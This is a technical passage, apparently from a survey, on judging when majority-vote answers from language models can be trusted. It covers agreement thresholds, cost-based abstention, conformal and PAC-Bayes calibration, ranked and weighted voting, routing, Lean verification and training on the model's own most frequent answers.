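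Both models are long obsolete, so the scores are of historical interest. The result shows that low agreement can be a good reason to switch methods if the other method does better on the questions with low agreement, but not how often the answers above the threshold were right.

### The backfire study

Bahuguna tested whether agreement among samples could show when to stop voting early on hard questions. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each answered all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 64 times. For each question, Bahuguna compared the accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample, and used the term "backfire" for cases where the vote was less accurate.

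Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because large gains on a few questions outweighed the losses on many. The largest gains were 66 and 70 percentage points, and the largest losses were 47 and 46. These backfire rates count a fall from 5% to 0% the same as a fall of 47 points. Bahuguna formed the hypotheses using 47 of the questions and registered them before testing the other 151, where the backfire rates were 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

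The agreement gate first draws four or eight samples. If the leading answer's share reaches the threshold, the gate returns that answer. Otherwise, it takes a vote over 64 samples. Bahuguna tried both sample sizes with thresholds from 0.50 to 1.00 in steps of 0.05. None of the 22 combinations meaningfully beat the plain 64-sample vote. With eight samples and a threshold of 0.75, the gate scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, within 0.2 points of plain voting. It used about 40 samples per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama, instead of 64.

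There was room for improvement, since a router that knew the answer key and chose the best number of samples for each question would have scored 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. Bahuguna estimates that these figures are a few points too high because the same samples were used both to choose the number and to measure the result. Bahuguna does not explain why the gate failed, but the gate's design is probably part of the reason. When at least six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 will usually have the same winner, so the gate and the plain vote rarely return different answers. Google's rule could gain more because it switched to a different method.

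The next table shows how often the leading answer was right at different levels of agreement among all the samples.

| Leader's vote share | Qwen questions | Qwen correct | Llama questions | Llama correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% to under 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to under 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

On these figures, accepting only answers with at least half the votes would have raised Qwen's accuracy on accepted answers only slightly, from 36.9% to 38.0%, and left 28% of the questions unanswered. Llama's accuracy would have risen from 31.3% to 31.9%, with 40% unanswered. A 75% threshold would have helped Qwen much more but left 70% of the questions unanswered. The answers Llama's samples agreed on most were right least often, but that band had only 35 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16%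 to 45%.

Bahuguna also tried two measures of the model's confidence in its words. The first was the average uncertainty of all the tokens in a response, and a gate built on it did no better than the agreement gate. The answer is only one of about 600 tokens, so this average mostly measures how predictable the prose is. The second measure compared the probability of the chosen option letter with that of the next likeliest letter. Even when a sample's answer differed from the winning one, its chosen letter was typically hundreds of millions of times as likely as the next. Across the whole test, 82% of correct samples passed a high confidence level, compared with 76% of wrong ones. Within a single question there was no detectable difference, so this measure could not help choose between competing answers.

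The study covers only one benchmark and two small models that were not trained for long reasoning, and Llama's one-sample accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its gate fell back on more voting, so the study did not test abstention directly. Bahuguna compared the gate only with a full 64-sample vote, not with a plain vote that used the same average number of samples.

More capable models can have the same problem. Bahuguna cites a 2026 paper by Zhang and others, in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. About 60% of their errors had a consistency of at least 80% across reworded versions of the question. Roughly 6% of all their answers were therefore consistent and wrong, so an 80% consistency threshold would still have left an error rate of at least about 6% among accepted answers.

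### Setting the threshold from costs

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains 1 unit, acting on a wrong one loses $L$ units, and abstaining gains or loses nothing. If the answer is right with probability $q$, the expected result of acting on it is $q-L(1-q)$. This is positive when

$$q>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The answer must therefore be more than 50% likely to be right if $L$ is 1, and more than 90% if $L$ is 9. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent score, which adds $1-\tau$ for a right answer and subtracts $\tau$ for a wrong one. Answering then raises the expected score only when accuracy exceeds $\tau$.

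The probability $q$ has to be calibrated, meaning that answers with an estimated probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. A vote share is not calibrated. In the earlier example with one right answer at 0.40 and four wrong ones at 0.15, the leading answer after 40 samples was right about 97% of the time, which is high enough for $L=9$, even though its share was usually well below one half. In Bahuguna's data, Qwen's answers with 50% to 75% of the votes were right only 27.7% of the time, which is too low even for $L=1$.

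The table shows the total gain or loss from applying three thresholds to Bahuguna's 198 questions.

| Accept the leader if its share is | Qwen, right–wrong | Qwen, $L=1$ | Qwen, $L=9$ | Llama, right–wrong | Llama, $L=1$ | Llama, $L=9$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| any size | 73–125 | −52 | −1,052 | 62–136 | −74 | −1,162 |
| at least 50% | 54–88 | −34 | −738 | 38–81 | −43 | −691 |
| at least 75% | 31–28 | +3 | −221 | 10–25 | −15 | −215 |

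A user who treated the vote share as a probability would accept answers at 50% when $L$ is 1, and would lose 34 units with Qwen. Qwen gains only at the 75% threshold, and that gain of 3 units from 59 answers could easily be luck. For Llama, and for either model when $L$ is 9, answering none of the questions would have been better.

A limit on the average error rate is a weaker requirement than the cost rule. Suppose that $L$ is 9, that 95 of 100 answers with high agreement are right, and that 85 of another 100 with less agreement are right. The first group gains 50 units and the second loses 50. Accepting both groups meets a 10% limit on the average error rate but gives no net gain, so a user who wants the best result would accept only the first group.

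Abstaining may also deserve a penalty, for example because a person must then spend time answering the question. If this penalty is $c$, the threshold falls to $(L-c)/(1+L)$. With $L=9$ and $c=1$, it is 80% instead of 90%.

### Conformal calibration

Dong and Shinnou's method limits the error rate among accepted answers. Another method, called conformal calibration, uses labelled questions to decide how many of the leading answers to report. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, applies it to ten samples per question:

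1. For each labelled question, rank the sampled answers by their votes and place a flag meaning "none of these" after the last one.
2. Record the rank of the correct answer, or the rank of the flag if no sample gave the correct answer.
3. Sort the recorded ranks from smallest to largest. With $n$ labelled questions and a permitted failure rate of $\alpha$, let $M$ be the rank at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.
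4. For each new question, report the top $M$ entries, including the flag if it is among them.

With 500 labelled questions and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the position is 451. If the correct answer came first on at least 451 of the questions, $M$ is 1 and the method reports only the leading answer. The guarantee holds because a new question from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 501 positions when sorted together with the labelled ones. Its correct answer, or the flag if that answer is missing, is therefore among the top $M$ entries with probability at least 451/501, which is just over 90%. This argument holds whether or not the leading answer has a majority.

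The table gives some of Mouzouni's results for GPT-4.1. HumanEval is a programming test.

| Test | $M$ | Leading answer correct | Report includes a correct answer | Guarantee met | Reports with the flag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 1 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| MMLU | 2 | 79.8% | 83.8% | 98.0% | 88.6% |
| HumanEval | 2 | 64.6% | 70.7% | 96.3% | 72.0% |

On MMLU and HumanEval, the method met its 90% guarantee largely by reporting the flag. When $M$ is 2 and seven samples answer B and three answer C, the method reports B and C. If all ten answer B, it reports B and the flag. It therefore flags every question on which the samples are unanimous, including those the model gets right. The guarantee is valid, but the flag is a poor guide to which answers to reject.

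Mouzouni also reports a "reliability level", an estimate of how often the leading answer is right across a whole task. It ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA figure is doubtful because GPT-4.1 graded its own answers without reference answers. On tests with independent grading, GPT-4.1 approved 38% to 94% of the wrong answers it judged, depending on the test and the model that wrote them. The reliability level is also an average over questions, so a leading answer with four of ten votes may be much less reliable than one with all ten.

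### Certifying a rule after tuning it

A user who tries many prompts, sample sizes and stopping rules on the same labelled questions will tend to pick one that did well partly by luck. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* measured this by choosing the best of 25 set-ups for gpt-4.1-mini on 150 GSM8K questions. An ordinary 95% upper limit on that set-up's error rate was too low in 22.5% of random splits, rather than the expected rate of about 5%.

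The paper's remedy belongs to a family of methods known as PAC-Bayes, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Before seeing any labelled data, the user gives each set-up a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Let $\hat{e}$ be the chosen set-up's error rate on $n$ labelled questions, $e$ its true error rate and $w$ its weight. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every set-up and every $n$ at once:

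$$\hat{e}\ln\frac{\hat{e}}{e}+(1-\hat{e})\ln\frac{1-\hat{e}}{1-e}\le\frac{1}{n}\left[\ln\frac{1}{w}+\ln\frac{2\sqrt{n}\,n(n+1)}{\delta}\right].$$

The left side measures how far apart the two error rates are, so the largest $e$ that satisfies the inequality is an upper limit on the true error rate. One experiment with gpt-4.1-mini considered four possible sample sizes with equal weights. The chosen size was five, and voting over five samples got 26 of 659 GSM8K questions wrong, or 3.9%. The right side is then about 0.032, which gives an upper limit of 10.9%. The error rate on the other half of the test questions was also 3.9%.

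The limit held in all 12,000 random splits tried, which suggests that it is looser than a 95% guarantee needs to be. Much of the looseness comes from allowing the user to stop labelling at any time. If the user fixes the number of labelled questions in advance, a related bound gives 6.6% instead of 10.9%. With $L=9$, the error rate must be below 10% for accepting every answer to be worthwhile, and only the tighter bound would show that it is.

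Certifying a low error rate takes many labelled questions. With four set-ups, it takes 571 questions to show that a 10% error rate is below 20%, and 4,076 to show that a 2% error rate is below 4%. With 24 set-ups, these numbers rise to only 626 and 4,388. The certificate covers a set-up's error rate over all questions, so it cannot show which individual answers to accept.

### When new questions differ from the labelled ones

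All three methods assume that new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. Suppose that, among the answers a threshold accepts, those to easy questions are right 98% of the time and those to hard questions are right 60% of the time. If hard questions account for 10% of the accepted answers in the labelled set but half of those in use, the error rate rises from 5.8% to 21%. The vote shares may not show this increase, because the accepted answers all pass the same threshold.

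Accuracy can differ even between sets of questions from the same benchmark. Qwen's one-sample accuracy was 41.8% on the 47 GPQA questions that Bahuguna explored first and 34.2% on the full set. A threshold also may not transfer between tests, since 48% of GPT-4.1's answers with at least 80% agreement on GPQA were wrong in Ding's audit.

Mouzouni lists three ways the assumption can fail: someone selects the test questions by hand, the provider updates the model, or an adversary chooses questions after seeing the labelled set. If only the mix of questions has changed and the new mix is known, reweighting the labelled questions to match it can correct the guarantee. In the example, each accepted answer to a hard question would count five times as much as before, and each accepted answer to an easy one five ninths as much, which gives the correct error rate of 21%. Reweighting does not help after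 a model update, because the model's accuracy on each kind of question may also have changed. Mouzouni's remedy is to calibrate again on fresh data.

A user can detect such a change by checking a random sample of the accepted answers. At an error rate of 5.8%, 50 accepted answers would contain about three mistakes on average, and at 21% they would contain ten or eleven.

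## What to do when no answer reaches the threshold

Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, sampled 99 answers from a language model to the question of who wrote the novel *Intensity*. Stephen King received 47 votes, and Dean Koontz, the correct answer, received 42. Another answer was "Steven King", so merging the two spellings gives King 48 votes, or 48.5%. Requiring a majority rejects this wrong answer but still leaves the user without the right one.

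| Next step | What it adds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| More samples | A better estimate of how often the model gives each answer | The model may keep repeating a mistake |
| Abstention | Nothing, but it avoids the harm of a wrong answer | The question stays open |
| Human review | A person's knowledge | Time and expense |
| Second vote among the leaders | A direct comparison of the answers | The right answer may not be among them |
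| Another model | Different training | The two models may share errors |
| Program or formal proof | A calculation or a checked argument | It may address a different problem |

More samples help when the leading answer misses the threshold by chance. An answer with a probability of 0.6 fails to get a majority 37% of the time with ten samples, but only 3% of the time with 100. But if King is the model's most likely answer, more samples will only make that clearer.

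A second vote or a new way of counting can find the right answer only if some sample contains it. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) separates selection errors, where the right answer is present but loses, from coverage errors, where it is missing. An answer with probability $q$ appears at least once in $k$ samples with probability $1-(1-q)^k$. If $q$ is 5%, that probability is 56% for 16 samples and 87% for 40. If the model never gives the right answer, the probability stays at zero however many samples are drawn.

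Abstention can be useful even where voting adds little. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) cites a finding that variation between AI agents' runs on multi-step tasks helped to decide when to abstain, but plurality voting raised accuracy by only 0–2 points because agents commit to their early mistakes.

If a person reviews the rejected questions, the value of the review depends on that person's accuracy. Under the earlier payoffs, where a right answer gains one unit and a wrong one loses nine, a reviewer who is right 95% of the time gains 0.5 units per question on average. The review is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. The user should measure the reviewer's accuracy on rejected questions, since these may be harder than the rest.

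### Asking each sample for a ranking

An ordinary sample gives one answer, so it contains no second choice for a runoff to use. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, prompted models to end each chain of reasoning with a ranking, usually of four or five answers. They combined the rankings in three ways:

- Instant runoff eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and moves those votes to the next choice on each ranking. It repeats this until one answer has more than half the votes.
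- The Borda count adds up points for each place, as in the elections described earlier.
- Mean reciprocal rank gives an answer 1 for a first place, 1/2 for a second place and 1/3 for a third place, then averages over the samples.

One of their examples has eight samples. Three rank the answers a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and three rank them c, a, b. The table shows the result under each method.

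| Method | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|:---:|
| First choices only | 3 | 2 | 3 | Tie |
| Runoff after eliminating b | 3 | – | 5 | c |
| Borda count | 17 | 15 | 16 | a |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.63 | a |

In the runoff, c beats a with 62.5% of the votes, although only three of the eight samples put c first. Head to head, however, b beats c by 5–3 and a beats b by 6–2, so no answer beats both of the others. An instant runoff ends with some answer above 50% unless there is a tie, so passing 50% in the final round cannot replace the original threshold.

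The researchers tested the methods with eight samples per question. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over six tests for four of their models, all now obsolete.

| Model | Plain vote | Instant runoff | Borda | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.1 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.0 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 71.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4 | 76.3 | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.9 | 87.4 | 87.1 | 87.3 |

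The gain was about five points for GPT-3.5 but at most half a point for GPT-4. Most of GPT-3.5's gain came from two tests, one on dates and one on unscrambling words. Rankings also produced fewer ties. On CommonsenseQA, the plain vote tied on 5.1% of questions, compared with 2.3% for reciprocal rank.

A ranking adds useful evidence if samples that put a wrong answer first tend to put the right one second, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from this. On WikiData, a test of factual knowledge, the ranked methods beat the plain vote even when each ranking contained only one answer, as an ordinary ballot does. The ranked methods' different prompt may therefore explain part of the gain, although it lowered accuracy on WikiData when the researchers took a single response.

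### Giving confident samples more weight

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, keep one answer per sample but weight it by the model's confidence. In their best version, the model rates each finished response as 0 for wrong or 1 for right, and the confidence score $c_i$ is the probability it gives to the token "1". With $m$ samples, the weight of sample $i$ is

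$$w_i=\frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{c_j/T}}.$$

The answer with the largest total weight wins. A very high $T$ makes this a plain count, while at a very low $T$ the most confident sample determines the winner. Suppose two samples of the bicycle question answer 40 with a confidence of 0.5, and one answers 25 with a confidence of 0.9. At $T=1$ the answer 40 wins, but at $T=0.5$ the answer 25 wins, with an unnormalized weight of 6.05 against 5.44.

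Across nine open-weight models and four tests, the weighted vote was 1.1% more accurate in relative terms than a plain vote when both used ten samples. The plain vote needed 18.6 samples on average to match the weighted vote with ten. When both used five samples, the relative gain was 1.6%.

Weighting can even correct a systematic error. Suppose that there are two options, that the right one has probability $p$, and that right and wrong samples have average weights $w_R$ and $w_W$. With enough samples, the weighted vote selects the right answer when

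$$p\,w_R>(1-p)\,w_W.$$

In the earlier example where the wrong answer had a probability of 55%, right samples would need an average weight only 22% higher than wrong ones. The weights have to differ between answers to the same question. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and reports those figures as its confidence. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but all the answers to a question get the same weight, so weighting doesn't change the result of any vote.

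Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore took pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question and measured how often the right one had the higher score. For each kind of confidence, the last column below shows how many samples a ten-sample weighted vote saved compared with a plain vote.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | Right answer scores higher | Samples saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
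| Stated rating, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated rating, 0–100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of the rating "1" | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated scores were the least useful for voting. Even the best source ranked the right answer higher in fewer than two thirds of pairs, and it failed when Sakai and colleagues obtained such ratings from Qwen3-1.7B. The top-rated quarter of votes were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% of all votes. In Althoubi's comparison, no weighting method reliably beat a plain count. Weighting almost never changed the winner, and when it did, the new winner was right 56.3% of the time. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports changes of +1.5, +0.4 and −0.8 percentage points for three training methods. The loss occurred with a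 model whose stated confidence took only a few different values. Before adopting any of these weights, a user should check on labelled questions that right answers score higher than wrong answers to the same question.

Repetition can also indicate confidence in an answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts off each chain of reasoning partway, generates the rest again and gives more weight to answers that recur. The paper proves that, with two possible answers, this weighting improves on a plain vote if right answers recur more often than wrong ones. The regenerated chains can also introduce answers that were missing from the original samples.

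Marina and colleagues instead used labelled questions to train a small program to rank the sampled answers. The program uses five features, including an answer's vote share relative to the leader's and whether the reasoning chains that led to it have similar steps. With Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things that are often obscure, this method was more accurate with 18 samples than a plain vote with 99. On MATH-500, it was only competitive with the other methods.

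### Delegating votes

Sakai and colleagues' method lets uncertain votes move to other answers. They drew 128 samples per question from Qwen3-1.7B and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group has one vote for its most frequent answer and keeps more of that vote the more its eight samples agree. The rest goes to groups with similar reasoning. To measure similarity, the method compares numerical representations of the text after subtracting the question's average, because otherwise all the groups look nearly alike. Each group splits the votes it receives in the same proportions as its own, and this repeats until all 16 votes have settled on answers.

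Suppose that $k$ of $n$ groups support answer A and the other $m$ support B. For every vote that A's groups keep, let them pass $x_A$ votes to B's groups, and define $x_B$ in the same way. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the final totals, then

$$V_A=k-x_AV_A+x_BV_B.$$

At the tipping point, both totals are $n/2$. Substituting this shows that B overtakes A when

$$n(x_A-x_B)>k-m.$$

In one philosophy question, ten groups gave a wrong answer and six gave the right one. The ten reached their answer by unrelated reasoning, while the six reasoned alike. On average, each of the ten kept 28.7% of its vote and passed 38.1% to the other side, so the ratio $x_A$ was 1.33. Each of the six kept 32.7% and passed 32.4%, so $x_B$ was 0.99. The left side of the inequality is about 5.4 and the right side is 4, so the formula predicts that the minority answer wins. In the full calculation, that answer received 8.94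 of the 16 votes.

Delegation helps when samples that agree and reason alike are more likely to be right, but it fails when the model is more consistent in its wrong answers than in its right ones. On an engineering question, two answers tied with seven groups each, and the method chose the wrong one because its groups were more unanimous.

On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, delegation scored 42.2% and the plain vote 40.7%. Among the 8,099 questions where fewer than 12 groups agreed, only delegation was right on 366 and only the plain vote was right on 185. The comparison is biased toward delegation, because the plain vote was taken over the 16 groups instead of the 128 samples and every tie counted as an error.

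### Rescues and regressions

Re-examining the leading answers can correct the result of a vote or make it worse. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a model judge ranked the candidates, and rules that combined its rankings with the vote counts chose the correct answer about 71% of the time, significantly more often than a plain vote on the same candidates. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) argues that an unreliable judge does no harm if it only breaks ties among acceptable answers, but is dangerous if it can overturn a correct consensus.

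*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* measures both effects. An override replaces the winning answer with another. It is a rescue if it changes a wrong answer to a right one, and a regression if it does the reverse. With $R$ rescues and $D$ regressions in $N$ cases, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta A=\frac{R-D}{N}.$$

Three open-weight models each answered 150 competition maths questions, starting with a vote over 16 samples. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. Choosing a correct sample whenever there was one would have raised accuracy to only 87.7%, because in most of the vote's failures no sample had the right answer.

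The researchers then obtained eight more answers from one of three sources: further reasoning by the same model, the output of programs it wrote, or another model. They overrode the vote only if enough of the eight agreed on a different answer. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last two columns are averages over the pairs of models.

| Answers that must agree | Same model | Programs | More accurate helper | Less accurate helper |
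|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 of 8 | +0.74 | +2.15 | +8.59 | −1.19 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.15 | +2.59 | +5.03 | −0.67 |
| 7 of 8 | 0 | +2.52 | +3.19 | +0.22 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | +1.70 | +0.30 | +0.52 |

More reasoning from the same model changed very little. When the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new responses repeated the wrong answer 31% of the time and agreed on a different answer only 4.5% of the time.

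Programs did better. Requiring six programs to agree produced 2.59 rescues per 100 cases and no regressions, while requiring five produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions. Running the code seems to matter, because in a separate test with gpt-oss-20b, running the programs led to 15 overrides and a gain of 3.3 points, while having the model predict their output led to no overrides. The 15 overrides involved only five different questions, so this evidence is limited.

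Requiring more answers to agree reduced the number of overrides but did not reliably make them better. For the more accurate helpers, 84% of overrides were rescues when seven of the eight answers had to agree, and 54% were rescues when all eight had to agree, although the unanimous cases came from only five questions.

Adding a more accurate helper can raise accuracy substantially, but in these comparisons the result was little or no better than using the helper alone. With Qwen3-30B as helper and five answers required to agree, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-8B rose from 69.6% to 83.6%. But a plain vote over the helper's eight responses scored 84.0%, so the 16 samples from R1-8B added computation without improving accuracy. Adding Qwen3-30B to gpt-oss-20b gave 86.0%, compared with 84.2% for Qwen3-30B alone with 16 samples, a difference that could be due to chance.

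### Sending disagreements to another model

Routing saves computation by calling a second model only when the first model's samples disagree. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, Saluru (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview three times on multiple-choice questions about things that video clips imply but do not show. If all three runs agreed, the system returned their answer. Otherwise, it sent the question to Claude Opus 4.8 with 24 still frames from the clip.

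On the 172 test questions, the runs disagreed on 31, or 18%.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Single Gemini call | 78.54% |
| Best of the three runs | 80.22% |
| Vote of the three runs | 77.38% |
| Routing disagreements to Claude | 82.03% |

The vote scored only about two questions lower than a single call. The best run is also a hard standard, because a user cannot identify it without the answer key. On a larger set of 1,001 questions, the runs disagreed on 20.7%, and routing scored 68.43%, compared with 67.00% for the best run. The entire gain came from questions where no answer reached the threshold, as it did with Gemini's fallback to a greedy answer.

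Saluru also tried accepting Claude's answer only when it matched Gemini's majority, which lowered the test score to 79.82%. Giving Claude 48 frames instead of 24 lowered it to 78.38%, so the number of frames mattered as much as the routing. The comparison does not include Claude's accuracy on all the questions, so routing may have done no better than Claude alone, as happened with R1-8B and its helper.

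Routing also does not correct unanimous errors. On the larger set, the final system got about 316 questions wrong, but only 207 had gone to Claude, so at least 109 of the 794 unanimous answers were wrong. Another model can help with such errors only if the system also consults it when the answers are unanimous, and Ding's results suggest that it will sometimes make the same mistake.

One alternative is to consult several models on every question. In *LLMs as a Jury*, a panel of other models chose among answers from Qwen3-235B and beat a plain vote on all five tests. On AIME 2024, the advantage grew from 6.6 points with four candidates to 20 points with 12, because the larger set was more likely to contain the answer the panel favored.

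### Checking an answer with a formal proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether such proofs could be used to decide which sampled answers to trust. For each of 378 MATH-500 problems, they drew 32 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and grouped equivalent answers. Another model, called a formalizer, translated the problem and each of the four leading answers into Lean, and a program searched for proofs.

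The system proved at least one answer on 28% of problems with a general coding model as formalizer, and on 79% with a model specialized in Lean proofs. The researchers accepted a proved answer only if enough samples supported proved answers and the answer led every unproved answer by a large enough margin. They set these thresholds on labelled problems, using the kind of error limit described in the previous section. With the specialized formalizer, the most cautious version of the rule certified a threshold in 17 of 20 random splits. It accepted an answer on about 48% of problems, and 98% of those answers were correct.

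A plain vote answered every problem and was right on 91%. Abstaining when confidence was low, without any proofs, gave answers to 89% of problems, and 97% of those answers were right. Compared with that, the proofs raised accuracy on accepted answers by about one point but left many more problems unanswered.

Proofs were least reliable where a user would most want to use them to overrule the vote. With the general formalizer, an unproved answer had more votes than the proved one on ten problems, and the proved answer was right on only one of them. When proved answers had at least three quarters of the samples, the leading proved answer was right 96% of the time, but agreement that strong would often be a good sign even without a proof.

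The weak point is the translation into Lean, because a proof establishes only the formal statement, which may leave out what the problem asks. For a problem whose answer was 129, one formal statement was only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129. The same statement with 130 in place of 129 would be just as easy to prove. After checking 45 examples by hand, the researchers estimated that only about 43% of the proved statements faithfully represented their problems.

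Failing to prove an answer in Lean is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong. The formalizer may have produced an invalid statement, Lean's library may lack a necessary fact, or the search may have run out of time. Bourigault and colleagues therefore treat unproved answers as unresolved, and their system abstains if too many samples support such answers.

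## Training a model on its own most frequent answers

A developer can also train a model on its own most frequent answer, treating that answer as correct. This makes the model more likely to give the same answer again. Nobody checks the answer first, so a mistake can affect the model's later answers too.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call this test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. For each question, the method works as follows:

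1. Sample 64 responses and extract their answers.
2. Take the plurality winner as the label, whatever its share.
3. Keep 32 of the responses for training. Give each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the model so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.
5. Repeat with the updated model, which produces new samples and a new label.

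### A wrong answer that starts with 30% of the votes

Suppose a model answers the bicycle question 40 times. The wrong answer 45 gets 12 votes, the correct answer 25 gets ten, and nine other wrong answers get two each. The label is 45, so the 12 samples with that answer earn a reward and the other 28, including the ten correct ones, earn nothing.

In a simple model of the training, each round multiplies the odds of the labelled answer by 1.5, and the other answers' shares shrink in proportion. If the label stays 45, the shares change as follows.

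| Rounds of training | Wrong answer 45 | Correct answer 25 | Other answers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| 2 | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| 3 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% | 2% |

The answer 45 has a majority after three rounds, although the model received no new information. A rule requiring more than half the votes would reject 45 before training and accept it afterwards. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also show that such training sharpens the answer distribution.

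Luck in the first round can change the outcome. With these starting probabilities, 25 gets more votes than 45 in about 30% of 40-sample tallies. If that happened in the first round, 25, the correct answer, would rise to 33% and 45 would fall to 27%, making 25 the model's most likely answer.

The usual training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward for the question and divides by the standard deviation. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, show that if a fraction $f$ of the samples earn the reward, each of them then counts for

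$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

This is 1.53 when the leader has 30% of the votes and 0.5 when it has 80%, so each rewarded sample counts about three times as much at 30%. The total for all rewarded samples differs much less, because fewer samples are rewarded when the leader has a smaller share.

### Why wrong labels can still help

In the example, the 18 samples with answers other than 45 and 25 are also wrong, so giving them no reward is correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". As a result, 45% of the rewards are correct even though the label is wrong, and the percentage is higher when wrong answers are more scattered. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, 37% of its labels were correct, but 92% of its rewards were. The leading answer had 16.6% of the votes on average.

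The 92% overstates how useful the rewards were. The model gave the correct answer only about 13% of the time, so giving every sample a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time, but the model would have learned nothing from it. When a question's label is wrong, every reward of 1 still goes to a wrong answer.

A better explanation is that questions affect one another. Each update combines changes from many questions and applies them to shared parameters. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong label. They estimated that the update still raised the expected accuracy on 82% of those questions.

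This works when the errors are unrelated. The sum of $n$ unrelated errors grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, while a signal common to all the questions grows as $n$. When rewards were computed from the true answers, randomly reversing up to 30% of them did not change the direction of the update, but reversing the same fraction by the same rule on every question ruined it. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect the method to fail on widely held misconceptions, and on questions that the model revisits until the errors accumulate.

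Their batches contained 256 questions, and the common signal became dominant at roughly 40 to 50 questions. Errors are less likely to cancel on AIME 2024, because it has only 30 questions and Zuo and colleagues trained on it for 80 episodes.

### Measured gains

The table shows the accuracy of single samples, in percent, before and after Zuo and colleagues' training. AMC is another set of competition maths problems.

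| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

After training, a single sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 83.4% of MATH-500 questions, compared with 66.4% for a vote over 64 samples before training. If training had only made the answer that had originally won the vote on each question more likely, accuracy could not have passed 66.4%, so training on some questions must have helped with others.

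Part of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish its answers within the token limit. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 2,339 tokens per answer on the easiest MATH-500 questions, with a limit of 3,072, and got 25.9% right. After training, it averaged 624 tokens and got 71.2% right. On the hardest questions, its accuracy rose less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

### Collapse onto one answer

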